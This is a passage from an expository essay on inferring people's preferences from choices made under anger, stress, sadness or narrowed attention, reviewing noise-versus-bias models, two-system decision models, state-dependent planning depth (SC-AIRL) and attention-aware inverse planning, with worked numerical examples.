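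The observer can't learn which condition is which from more data or faster computation. The Random condition is easy to recognise because it has no preferences. If both conditions have flexible rules, exchanging the two rules along with their switching probabilities leaves the fit unchanged, so someone has to label them, as in Pan and colleagues' method. A flexible angry rule also makes it harder to notice that a preference is missing from the model. A person choosing at random would almost never defend a friend in ten replies in a row, but an angry rule can fit those replies well. The observer would then mistake loyalty for anger, unless they had evidence of the person's mood besides the replies.

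## When emotion changes the choice and not only its consistency

Suppose the person can't wait and has to reply to the colleague's messages either kindly or angrily. They reply kindly 95% of the time when calm, but only 20% of the time when angry. A fall in β can't explain this, because noise alone can only lower the rate of kind replies to 50%. Either anger makes the person deviate systematically from what they want, or it changes what they want.

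### What a noise model does with the angry replies

If β is 3 when the person is calm, their calm replies imply that a kind reply is better by about 1. The observer looks for the β that best fits the replies sent in anger. Any positive β puts the chance of a kind reply above 50%, which is further from 20% than the 50% predicted at β = 0, so the best available value is 0. At that value, choices carry no information about what the person prefers, so the angry replies don't affect the observer's estimate of it.

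An observer who checked the fit would notice that it is poor. If the person answers 16 out of 20 messages angrily, a model that gives angry replies a probability of 80% makes that sequence about 47 times as likely as β = 0 does. But the inferred reward looks sensible, so an observer who looked only at the reward might not check the fit.

Even the sensible answer depends on how many messages the person answers in each mood. The observer could also infer that the person prefers to be unkind and that the calm replies are the random ones. Treating a calm reply as random worsens the fit more than treating an angry one as random, because 95% is further from an even split than 20% is. But once angry replies outnumber calm ones by more than about 2.6 to 1, this explanation fits better overall. The observer then concludes that the person wants to be unkind, although the person's behavior in each mood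 hasn't changed.

### Three other explanations

The table compares noise with three explanations that do fit the 20%. The last column gives each one's prediction if an angry reply becomes worse by 1, for example because a manager has started reading the messages.

| Explanation | What happens when the person is angry | Kind replies when angry | Kind replies once the manager is reading |
|---|---|---|---|
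| Noise | β falls to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| A reward for retaliation | an angry reply becomes 1.4 more valuable | 20% | 83% |
| A planner that works against the reward | β falls to −1.4 | 20% | 6% |
| A second decision process | a reflex sends an angry reply 79% of the time, and otherwise the person chooses as when calm | 20% | 21% |

Under the first explanation that fits, the person really wants to hurt the colleague for as long as the anger lasts. A handbook chapter, *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, distinguishes expected emotions, which people expect to feel as a result of what they do, from immediate emotions, which they feel while deciding. If the person looks forward to the satisfaction of hitting back, that satisfaction is an expected emotion and belongs in an ordinary reward function. The anger is an immediate emotion, and it can affect the choice even if the person expects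 no satisfaction.

A negative β reverses every preference, so it implies that angry people also tend to order the lunch they like least, which is hard to believe. But the model shows that irrational choices can be informative. Suppose an observer knew that β was −1.4 and was unsure only whether a kind reply was better or worse than an angry one by 1. Each angry reply would multiply the odds that the person wanted peace by about 4. *Human irrationality* argues more generally that the way people are irrational reveals something about their reward if the observer models it correctly. An observer who wrongly assumes rationality may do worse than one who learns nothing and keeps the prior. Wrongly assuming a negative β would be just as harmful, because the observer would conclude that someone who wanted a fight wanted peace.

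With a reflex, the person still wants peace, but their preferences usually don't affect the reply, so an angry reply is weak evidence about them. If the observer knows how often the reflex operates, an angry reply divides the odds that the person prefers kindness by only 1.2, while a kind reply multiplies them by 19. If the observer also has to estimate how often the reflex operates, they can attribute even a long run of angry replies to a more frequent reflex.

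The manager's arrival separates these three explanations only in their simplest forms. For example, a reflex that weakens when someone important is watching would produce much the same behavior as a reward for retaliation.

### Why bias is harder to handle than noise

Armstrong uses the price of a keyboard to argue that bias is a much worse problem than noise. In a well-known experiment, researchers asked students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more, which is an example of anchoring. In Armstrong's simplified version, a person values a cordless keyboard at $25, give or take some noise with a standard deviation of $5. If they have just thought about their number s, their answer becomes

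¾ × $25 + ¼ × s + noise

The simplest explanation is that the person values the keyboard at $25 and answers noisily. But if s averages about 50, the answers average $31.25. Over 25 answers, noise of the assumed size should average out to within about $2 of zero, so a gap of $6.25 rules this explanation out. Two others remain:

- The person values the keyboard at $25, and their planner is noisy and biased towards the number.
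- The person's planner is only noisy, and they really do value the keyboard at ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s.

Both predict exactly the same answers, and they are about equally complicated, so neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations can decide between them. An observer could penalise complicated rewards more heavily than complicated planners, which would give the right answer here. However, as Armstrong notes, people have genuinely complicated preferences in matters such as cooking and music. (He and Mindermann also proved a more general impossibility theorem about separating planners from rewards.)

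The replies example has the same structure as the keyboard example, with anger in place of the social security number. Either the person always prefers a kind reply by 1 and anger biases their planner by 1.4 the other way, or anger shifts their reward itself by 1.4. People easily pick the first explanation for the keyboard because they already know that a social security number doesn't affect what a keyboard is worth. But an insult may well be a good reason to answer less kindly. People disagree about whether anger affects what a kind reply is worth, so they lack the shared knowledge that settles the keyboard case.

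### Models with two modes

Loewenstein distinguishes between actual value, which is implied by a person's behaviour, and desired value, which reflects what the person considers to be in their own interest. Visceral factors can affect both. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early, and a mildly angry person can take their anger into account without doing anything foolish. As the feeling intensifies, the actual value of acting on it rises further above the desired value. Sleepy people stay in bed when they need to get up, and at the extreme they fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

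On this view, anger can be partly a change in the reward and partly a bias. Of the shift of 1.4 towards an angry reply, perhaps the person would endorse 0.4, because the insult deserved a firmer answer, and the other 1.0 is excess. Any other split predicts the same replies. Desired value depends on the person's own view of their interests, so the observer has to learn it from something besides the choices. Loewenstein considers one of his seven propositions especially easy to test because it doesn't involve desired value.

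In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2002) model drug use with two decision processes, a cold mode and a hot mode. In the cold mode, a person considers every option and consequence and picks what they prefer. In the hot mode, they take the drug whatever their preferences are. Cues such as a familiar place can trigger the hot mode, and past use makes this more likely. They contrast this with Loewenstein's model, in which, as they describe it, a person in a hot state maximises a "false" utility function.

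The two approaches can imply different responses to costs, as in the table above. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) argues that a high tax on drugs mainly discourages people in the cold mode, whose choices were not mistakes, and does little about compulsive use. A ban has many drawbacks, but it makes drugs hard to get at short notice, which matters most to people in the hot mode.

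The model also predicts that people will try to restrict their own future choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that addicts understand their susceptibility and manage it. Some check into locked clinics because they expect cravings and don't trust themselves to resist. Someone with a temper might similarly set their email program to hold every message for an hour. An observer who knows which choices a person made in the cold mode can infer the person's preferences from those choices and disregard the rest.

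Bernheim and Rangel support the hot mode with evidence from neuroscience. The brain has a fast system that learns to forecast how pleasant something will be. Addictive drugs act on this system directly, so it forecasts much more pleasure than the drugs deliver. This evidence is specific to drugs, so applying the model to anger would require similar evidence that angry people overestimate how satisfying a harsh reply will be. In *From neuroscience to public policy*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) stress that acting on a gut feeling is not in itself a malfunction. People with damage to the forecasting system have trouble making even fairly simple choices.

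### Inferring the goals of a person with two systems

Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, turns a model of this kind into an IRL method. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. Each has its own reward function, r₁ or r₂. If a* is the action with the highest r₁, doing anything else takes self-control, and the person picks the action a that maximises

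r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

The number ψ sets how large the penalty for self-control is. In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut, with r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1, and a kale smoothie, with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. The donut has a total value of −1 and the smoothie has a total value of 1 − ψ, so the dieter picks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

For one immediate choice, this is the same as adding ψr₁ to the reward. If r₁ favours an angry reply by 1, raising ψ from 0 to 1.4 produces the same behaviour as the reward for retaliation in the table. The method can distinguish the two systems because system 1 discounts the future more steeply, so choices with distant consequences depend almost entirely on r₂. With discount rates of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, a dieter who orders today for tomorrow picks the smoothie as long as ψ is at most 3.3. If both systems had the same discount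 rate, an observer could infer only the sum r₂ + ψr₁ from any number of choices.

Peysakhovich tested the method on simulated dieters who walked around a grid containing one donut and one smoothie, using the discount rates above and ψ = 5. Dieters who started close to the donut ate it. Those who started further away could detour around it to reach the smoothie, and the size of the detour depended on whether system 1 anticipated later self-control. In the "naive" version, system 1 ignored that possibility, so even a distant donut took self-control to resist and the dieter kept well away. In the "sophisticated" version, system 1 allowed for it, and the dieter passed one step from the donut.

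Three observers then inferred the rewards from a large number of walks. All of them knew the true discount rates.

| Observer's model | Naive dieter | Sophisticated dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational person | wrong: the dieter wants donuts | wrong: the dieter wants donuts |
| Naive two-system person | right: only system 1 favours donuts | wrong |
| Sophisticated two-system person | right order of preference | right: only system 1 favours donuts |

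When a dieter eats a nearby donut, the rational model wrongly infers that donuts have a positive reward, because it has no other way to explain the choice. An assistant that relied on this model would offer the dieter a donut when the alternative was nothing, which would leave the dieter worse off as measured by r₂.

The two-system models did well under favourable conditions, with nearly noiseless choices and no real people. Even so, a wrong assumption about whether system 1 takes later self-control into account spoiled the inference in one of the two mismatched cases. Nobody has established which version describes people better, though Peysakhovich finds the naive one, in which system 1 ignores later self-control, more plausible. The models were also hard to fit, and local search methods, which improve the fit in small steps, found very poor solutions.

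### Is the calm person right?

Peysakhovich explicitly assumes that r₂ is the person's true utility. Bernheim and Rangel likewise treat cold preferences as the true ones. Some economists reject this division between true and other preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer, whom Bernheim and Rangel quote, hold that a person's interests are whatever the person chooses, because there is no objective standard by which a choice could go against those interests. In their account, someone who avoids temptation has one stable set of preferences, including a preference for not having tempting options around.

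Bernheim and Rangel answer with the example of American visitors to London, who are often hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they strongly prefer to look left. The example is a convincing case of a systematic mistake because everyone knows what a pedestrian is trying to do, but the purpose of an angry reply is much less obvious.

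They also concede that choices alone can never prove that a choice was a mistake. They recommend a high standard of scientific evidence for judging one to be a mistake, because a government could use the same reasoning to condemn people's religion or reading as contrary to their "true" interests. Psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until fairly recently.

A different objection is that emotions are part of how people value things. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that human values are concepts that have become associated with good or bad feelings through past rewards. He draws on appraisal theories, in which an emotion results from evaluating a situation. Sadness, for example, may come from judging that something valued is gone for good. These evaluations change with circumstances, as they should. Rats normally dislike very salty water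 but begin to like it when they are short of salt. A person walking alone at night may fear a route that feels comfortable by day, and may be right to avoid it. Anger could likewise be a judgement that somebody has treated the person unfairly, and an observer who discarded the angry replies would lose evidence that the person cares about fair treatment.

Sotala distinguishes wanting something from liking it, which depend on different processes in the brain. He tentatively suggests that wanting without liking is closer to compulsion, so he doesn't conclude that every emotional impulse expresses a value. If the person feels driven to send the reply but takes no pleasure in it, his account gives little reason to count sending it as a preference. He also admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire to stop wanting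 the drug. The two-mode models address this conflict.

Calm people can also be the ones who are mistaken. Loewenstein describes a study by Christensen-Szalanski (1984), who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather avoid it, and none changed their minds before labour, but most did once they were in labour and in pain. An assistant that treated the calm preference as the true one would have withheld pain relief from women who were asking for it.

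Women who had already given birth changed their minds in the same way, so experiencing the pain doesn't seem to improve later calm judgements much. This weakens the objection that these women's calm judgements were poor because they didn't know how bad the pain would be. Loewenstein also proposes that people gradually forget how strongly visceral factors influenced them, so an observer who waits for the person to calm down can lose some of the information they need.

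The case also shows a weakness in one argument for cold preferences. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if hot states are very short, weighting each set of preferences by how often it prevails gives nearly all the weight to the cold ones. Under that rule, almost no one would get anaesthesia in childbirth, since labour takes up a tiny part of a life. But Bernheim and Rangel had in mind momentary choices with lasting consequences, such as taking a drug, whereas the benefit of anaesthesia comes mostly during the pain itself.

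A more defensible rule is to give more weight to the preference the person has in the emotional state in which they will experience the consequences. An angry reply can damage a working relationship for months, and the person will be calm for most of that time, so their calm preference should count for more. If they want to leave the room until they feel better, the benefit comes while they are still angry, so their angry preference should count for more. This rule still depends on the person understanding the situation when calm. Someone used to months of bullying may think clearly about it only when a new insult makes them angry, and their angry replies may then be better evidence of how they want to be treated.

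## Discounting, planning depth and attention that depend on state

Anger may make a person look less far ahead, or keep them from noticing what they could lose, without changing their preferences or β. In the insulting-message example, either effect could make the angry reply the more likely choice, and an observer who can only model noise will misinterpret both.

### Telling a short view from noise

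The angry reply brings satisfaction worth 2 at once and does damage worth −4 one step later. Suppose the person sends it 5% of the time when calm (β = 3, γ = 0.75) and 38% of the time when angry. Either a fall in β to 0.5 or a fall in γ to 0.54 would explain the increase. The fall in γ would do so with β still at 3, because the later damage would then count for only about 2.2 when the person chooses. The two explanations predict different rates of sending the reply when the damage arrives sooner or later than usual.

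| When the damage comes | Calm | Angry, noisier (β = 0.5) | Angry, shorter view (γ = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| One step later | 5% | 38% | 38% |
| Two steps later | 32% | 47% | 92% |

If anger only adds noise, the person will sometimes insult the colleague to their face. If anger makes the person look less far ahead, they will hold back when the colleague is in the room, but will almost always send the reply when the colleague is away and won't read it for a while. Noise alone could not produce the 92%.

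An observer who assumed β = 3 and γ = 0.75 throughout would attribute the short-sighted choices to a taste for retaliation. The satisfaction of replying would seem to be worth 2 when the damage is immediate, 2.8 when it comes one step later and 3.1 when it comes two steps later. A stable preference wouldn't grow with the delay, so an observer who sees choices with varied delays might notice the mistake. An observer who sees only one delay wouldn't, because a taste for retaliation would fit those choices perfectly well.

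### Stress, sadness and impatience

Psychologists measure discounting by offering people a smaller amount of money soon or a larger amount later. They often summarise the choices with a hyperbolic formula, in which an amount A after a delay D is worth

A / (1 + kD)

A higher k means more impatience. With k = 0.01 per day, €40 in 30 days is worth about €31 now, and with k = 0.03 it is worth about €21.

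Stress is the best-studied case, and on average it seems to have little effect on discounting. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, combined 11 studies with 1,097 participants. Each study compared a stressful condition, such as giving a speech or holding a hand in very cold water, with an unstressed one. Stress increased discounting by 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from a decrease of 0.20 to an increase of 0.57. Without one study of 60 people in China that had an unusually large effect, the estimate shrinks to 0.03, with an interval from a decrease of 0.11 to an increase of 0.17, which is consistent only with small average effects.

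An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies found a moderate to large effect of stress on discounting. However, only a minority of those studies induced stress in an experiment. Others used questionnaires about stressful lives, and people with stressful lives also tend to differ in income and education, which are related to discounting too.

Large effects in opposite directions could average out to a small one. The results in the newer meta-analysis varied more than chance would explain. Stressed people became more impatient in a Kenyan study of 278 people and an Israeli study of 191, but less impatient in a Canadian study of 14. In *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting Under Acute Stress*, Lempert, Porcelli and colleagues (2012) led half of their participants to expect to give a videotaped speech. According to Forbes and colleagues, participants who generally find life stressful became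 more patient when stressed, while those who don't became less patient.

The body's stress response may also make people either more or less patient. Taking hydrocortisone, which raises cortisol, makes people favour sooner rewards. Yohimbine strengthens the action of noradrenaline, and researchers have linked the resulting rise in blood pressure to more patient choices. If so, higher arousal in the narrow sense could go with more patience. But a Swiss study of 142 men tested some straight after stress and others 20 minutes later, when cortisol is near its peak, and found no effect at either time.

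Most of the 11 studies also measured discounting by how often people chose the sooner amount. With this measure, as with a count of accepted gambles, a change in β can look like a change in preference, in this case a change in impatience.

Sadness has clearer effects. Lerner, Li and Weber (2013), in *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, randomly assigned people to a sad or a neutral condition in three experiments. To avoid waiting three months for a payment, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the median neutral participant. If the median neutral participant would accept €60 now instead of €100 in three months, the median sad participant would accept between about €40 and €52. Disgust had no such effect, so not every unpleasant emotion makes people impatient.

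Sad participants were more impatient only when they could be paid immediately. A lower γ or a higher k can't represent this, because it would make people more impatient about every delay. A better model multiplies the value of every delayed payment by one extra factor, here between 0.66 and 0.87. The factor cancels out when both payments are in the future, so a sad person choosing between a payment in three months and one in six would be as patient as anybody else.

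Later evidence on sadness and other negative feelings is mixed. *Does sadness bring myopia*, an experiment with college students, also found that induced sadness made people less willing to wait, especially for larger amounts. But *Interactions between decision-making and emotion in behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease* found no significant effect of positive or negative emotion on discounting in healthy people (p = 0.139), although patients with Alzheimer's disease became more impatient in the negative condition. The healthy group had only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

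Some related findings have failed to replicate. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports three replication attempts, which confirmed only that imagining future events changes discounting. The experiments manipulated what people thought about, not what they felt, though thoughts of death and poverty are hardly emotionally neutral.

Anxious people seem to discount delayed rewards more. Domínguez Rojas and Velo Higueras (2025), in *Delay discounting and anxiety*, reviewed 25 studies with 12,728 participants, and most of the studies found a positive relationship. This result compares anxious people with calmer people, so it doesn't show that a person becomes more impatient as their anxiety rises.

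A model could reasonably include a present-bias term for sadness. For stress, it should start by assuming no average effect and let the direction of the effect vary between people. These studies offer little guidance on how to model anger.

### One reward and several planning depths

A person who discounts gives distant outcomes less weight, while a person with a planning depth of h counts everything within h steps and ignores the rest. Suppose the only damage from the angry reply is losing a job three steps later, valued at −40. With γ = 0.54, the loss still counts as 6.3, so even the short-sighted person above would wait. Someone who plans only two steps ahead counts the satisfaction but not the loss, and so sends the reply.

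*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) proves that no discount rate can reproduce such a cut-off, because powers of γ get smaller but never reach zero. It also cites experiments in which time pressure made people plan less far ahead, and in which people stopped thinking through a course of action once it involved a large loss. Standard IRL assumes that people plan over the whole future, and earlier methods that limited planning depth used one depth for each person or one for everyone. The paper's method, SC-AIRL, lets the depth vary from state to state.

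SC-AIRL builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that performs the task. The other, a discriminator, estimates whether a given action came from a participant or from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and f is a learned score for actions. Training raises f for actions that participants take more often than the policy does, and then trains the policy to earn a high f. The two steps alternate until the discriminator can barely tell the policy from the participant. In the version that SC-AIRL uses, f is the inferred reward. (Standard AIRL adds a term to f that doesn't affect which policy is best.)

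SC-AIRL replaces the single policy with several, one for each planning depth. All of them share the same reward. The policy for depth h learns from rewards that it adds up explicitly over h steps, and a separate network, called a critic, estimates the value of everything after that. A router then assigns each depth a probability p(h | s) in each state, so the predicted chance of an action is

π_mix(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

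Suppose a pedestrian is at the kerb with a car nearby. The pedestrian would step forward 80% of the time under the two-step policy and 30% of the time under the ten-step policy. If the router assigns a probability of 70% to the two-step policy and 30% to the ten-step policy, the model predicts a 65% chance that the pedestrian steps forward.

The inferred depth is only a rough proxy for how far ahead a person looks, because the policies also use critics to estimate future rewards. With a perfect critic, even a two-step policy would have all the information it needed about the future, and policies of every depth would choose the same actions on average. Real critics are imperfect, so h determines how much a policy relies on rewards it has collected and how much on the critic's estimate.

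SC-AIRL is trained in two stages. The first stage learns the reward and the policies while giving every planning depth equal weight in every state. The second freezes both and fits the router to the participant's actions. Kim and colleagues also tried training everything together, but the resulting models predicted individual actions less well. Because the reward is frozen before the router is fitted, what the router learns about a person's changing foresight cannot correct the estimate of their preferences.

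### How well SC-AIRL predicts people

The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant in two road games. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on a map seen from above. They could move in four directions or do nothing. They earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the colour of the car. The possible planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps.

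In the second game, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake other cars. They could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing ("idle"), and their points grew with the square of their speed. Nearly three quarters of the drives ended in a crash. The planning depths ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

The researchers tested all the models on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training. Accuracy is the share of moments at which the person took the action the model predicted as most likely.

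| Method | Accuracy, pedestrian game | Accuracy, highway game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 0.485 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL was the most accurate of the methods that learn a reward. In the pedestrian game, more than half of its gain over standard AIRL came from limiting the planning depth, and varying the depth within an episode added only 0.030. In the highway game, varying the depth within an episode added 0.043, about half of the total gain.

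In the highway game, always guessing "idle" would have been more accurate than SC-AIRL, because participants left the controls alone at 79.4% of the test moments. But when the models played the games themselves, SC-AIRL behaved more like the participants than standard AIRL did. In the pedestrian game, standard AIRL's waiting rate was 15.5 percentage points too low, while SC-AIRL's was 4.9 points too low.

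Part of the improvement may come from averaging several policies, regardless of their planning depths. Standard AIRL was often very confident and wrong, and an average of four policies is less extreme than any one of them. In the highway game, the average log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 4.4 for standard AIRL. Weighting SC-AIRL's four depths equally in every state reduced it to about 1.6, and the router reduced it only slightly more, to about 1.5.

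### Better prediction, much the same reward

SC-AIRL and standard AIRL learned similar rewards. For the average participant, the two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the highway game. Repeated runs of the same method, which differ only in random details of training, agreed about as closely. They correlated at 0.80 for SC-AIRL and 0.85 for standard AIRL in the pedestrian game, and at 0.87 and 0.83 in the highway game. If standard AIRL had been mistaking short-sightedness for preference, one might expect SC-AIRL to learn a noticeably different reward.

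Changing the planner thus altered the reward slightly more than retraining did in the pedestrian game, but not detectably more in the highway game. SC-AIRL's better predictions didn't show that it had corrected anyone's inferred preferences. The comparison also couldn't have shown which reward was closer to the truth, because nobody knows exactly what the participants wanted. Kim and colleagues say they don't treat the learned reward as an identifiable ground truth.

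During training, the researchers added their own bonus or penalty to the learned reward at the end of each episode, such as −50 for a highway crash. Some of the policies' caution may come from these additions and not from the inferred preferences.

An overall correlation can also miss differences in the situations that matter most. The researchers sorted moments in the pedestrian game into ten kinds, by whether the person was on a road and how close the nearest car was. Both methods' rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. The methods differed most when the person was off the road and a car was very close. There, standard AIRL's reward favoured stepping forward by 0.20 (on a scale where 1 is the maximum) and SC-AIRL's by only 0.05. This difference could be a real correction of a short-sighted choice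 or an error in SC-AIRL.

### What the inferred depth says about anxiety

The pedestrian-game participants also filled in the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. More anxious people had less variable planning depths (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). When the researchers controlled for game score, the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant (p = 0.108).

The study measured anxiety with a questionnaire that participants answered once, after the game. Half of the questions concern how people feel at the time, but the researchers added the two halves into one score. The result therefore can't show whether a pedestrian plans less far ahead when frightened than when calm.

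The correlation is also fragile because it depends on how long the researchers trained the router. When they stopped training at the point that gave the best predictions, the correlation was only −0.08. They used a longer training run, which predicted slightly less well but measured depth more consistently. They also simulated people who each had their own mix of depths but used the same mix in every state. The fitted model still produced a correlation of −0.24, so anxious people may differ in which depths they use overall rather than in how they change depth between states.

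They also compared planning depth near a car with planning depth in safer situations. Near cars, people planned less deeply in the pedestrian game and more deeply in the highway game. In both games, the shift tended to be larger in people who rated themselves as more impulsive on a questionnaire. This relationship was significant only in the highway game, where estimates of the size of each person's shift were inconsistent across repeated training runs. So greater self-reported impulsiveness doesn't always go with shallower planning.

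Kim and colleagues acknowledge that noise that increases only near cars could also produce an apparent shift in planning depth. This is the ambiguity in the table at the start of the section, and SC-AIRL does not resolve it. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by changing people's foresight directly, for example through time pressure. The router could take a measure of emotion as an extra input, but the reward would stay the same unless the training procedure also changed.

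### Things people don't notice

People can also choose badly because they overlook something that matters to them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who drives over a patch of ice. The driver may have seen the ice and not minded it, or may not have noticed it because they are used to a warm climate, where ice is rarely worth looking for. Standard IRL assumes that the driver noticed everything, so it can only conclude that the driver didn't mind the ice.

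Attention-aware inverse planning reverses the usual problem. The observer knows the reward and tries to infer what the person pays attention to. In the model, the person forms a simplified picture C of the situation, containing only some of the objects, and then acts as well as possible as if nothing else existed. The probability of forming a given picture is

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, C) − |C| + Σ b_i n_i(C))

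V(s, C) is the reward the person would really get by acting on that picture, and |C| is the number of objects in it, which represents mental effort. n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i, such as ice patches, and b_i is the person's bias towards noticing that type. A negative b_i makes them likely to overlook it.

Suppose noticing an ice patch would save the driver 8 points on average, minus 1 for the effort. Noticing is then better by 7, and an unbiased driver does it 99.9% of the time. A bias of −10 makes noticing worse by 3, and the driver does it only 5% of the time. If the ice is next to parked cars and noticing it would save 40 points, the same bias has practically no effect.

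The observer sees the driver's actions but not the picture. To find the biases, the method calculates the probability of the actions under each possible picture, weights it by the probability of that picture, and adds up the results. It then searches for the values of b that maximize this total.

### The driving tests

Banerjee and colleagues first tried the method in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and ice patches, where a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers with random biases, then estimated the biases from the routes. The method recovered biases about cones and ice well but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every simulated driver notices parked cars, whatever their bias, so the routes contain little evidence of that bias.

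They then checked whether standard IRL could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. The observer knew the true reward and could adjust β, the share of completely random actions, the discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. Even after fitting all four, the model's behaviour was noisier than the real driver's, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had crossed two of the ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model crossed one and mostly avoided the other.

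An observer could have noticed that something was wrong here, but the researchers had looked for a scene that would show the problem, and they gave standard IRL only a few ways to change the reward. A more flexible reward function might have fitted the routes well and still been wrong about what the driver wanted.

The larger test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. Each simulated driver could pay attention to only one other vehicle, and three biases about how vehicles were moving affected which one the driver chose. In one scene, a driver who noticed the vehicle ahead went around it, while a driver who noticed only a vehicle behind drove straight on and crashed. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The test did not estimate the attention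 of human drivers.

### Unnoticed or unvalued

Someone may make the same choice because they overlook a consequence or because they care little about it, but the two cases respond differently to change. Suppose the person who received the insulting message sends an angry reply 80% of the time, with β = 3 throughout. They may care about the damage as much as they do when calm but notice it only 21% of the time, or they may always notice it but care about half as much.

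| Change | Angry replies if the damage often goes unnoticed | Angry replies if the person cares half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| The damage becomes three times as large | 79% | almost 0% |
| A reminder makes sure the person notices it | 5% | 80% |

Greater damage barely changes the behaviour of someone who rarely notices it, but a reminder makes them act as they would when calm. Someone who notices the damage but cares less about it responds to greater damage, but a reminder has little effect on them. This difference would be smaller in Banerjee and colleagues' model, because larger stakes also attract more attention there. An angry person might also take a reminder as a reproach and reply even more harshly.

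### Imprecise values that look like noise

Attention may also affect how precisely people judge the things they do notice. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* (Mikhael, Lai and Gershman, 2021) proposes that precision takes effort, so people make that effort only when enough reward is at stake. In this theory, the background level of dopamine signals how much reward is available and therefore how much precision is worth the effort.

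When information is imprecise, a sensible person falls back on what is typical of the situation. Their estimate of an option's value is

estimate = w × observed value + (1 − w) × typical value

The weight w equals q / (q + q₀), where q is the precision of the new information and q₀ is the precision of the person's prior expectations. If M is the reward at stake and κ sets how much effort attention takes, the best choice of q is 2M/κ − q₀, or zero if that is negative. When κ and q₀ are both 1, raising M from 1 to 2 raises w from 0.5 to 0.75. With these values, w is 0 if M is 0.5 or less, because attention isn't worth the effort.

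Low precision pulls the estimates of all options towards the same typical value. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 3, and the typical value is 2. With w = 0.5, the person values them at 1.5 and 2.5, so the difference shrinks from 2 to 1. At β = 1, the chance of choosing the better option falls from 88% to 73%, as if β had halved. In simple cases, then, low dopamine should make people's choices look noisier. Mikhael and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats given a drug that blocks dopamine were more likely to abandon an option that had just paid off. They acknowledge that other studies have found more exploration when dopamine is high.

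The two accounts can also make opposite predictions. Suppose a person learns about two options, each worth 5. The first appears alongside an option worth 1, so the typical value is 3, and the second appears alongside an option worth 9, so the typical value is 7. With w = 0.5, the person judges the first to be worth 4 and the second 6, and at β = 1 chooses the second over the first 88% of the time.

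If higher dopamine improves precision and raises w to 0.9, the estimates become 4.8 and 5.2, and the preference weakens to 60%. If higher dopamine instead raises β from 1 to 2 and leaves the estimates unchanged, the preference strengthens to 98%. Mikhael and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind but have not run it.

The person has no real preference between the two options. An IRL observer who attributed the erratic choices to low β would still infer that the second option was better, when the person had only learned about it alongside more rewarding options.

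A similar error can make someone look impatient. In a typical experiment with animals, a longer pause follows the smaller, quicker reward, so that every trial takes equally long. Suppose an animal can have 3 units of juice after one second and then wait five, or 4 units after five seconds and then wait one. The larger amount gives more juice per minute, but animals seem to underestimate the pause after a reward. If the pause feels only a quarter as long as it is, the smaller amount seems to bring in juice almost twice as fast as the larger one. To an observer, the animal would appear to discount the future heavily, although it is trying to get the most juice over time and misjudges the pauses.

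Mikhael and colleagues attribute the underestimate to animals paying less attention to a pause whose outcome they can't influence. They don't claim this explains all discounting, since people also discount delayed money in questions where they don't sit through any delay.

### Modelling attention that shifts with emotion

Loewenstein's claim that intense emotion narrows attention would be easy to add to the model of Banerjee and colleagues. If anger raised the penalty for keeping track of each object from 1 point to 10, noticing the ice patch would save 8 points but lose 10, and the driver would notice it only 12% of the time. The driver would usually miss minor hazards of every kind but still notice major ones. Anger could also make particular things more noticeable, such as the most insulting phrase in a message, which the model would represent as a change in one of the biases b_i. The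 two versions predict different mistakes, but neither has been estimated in angry people.

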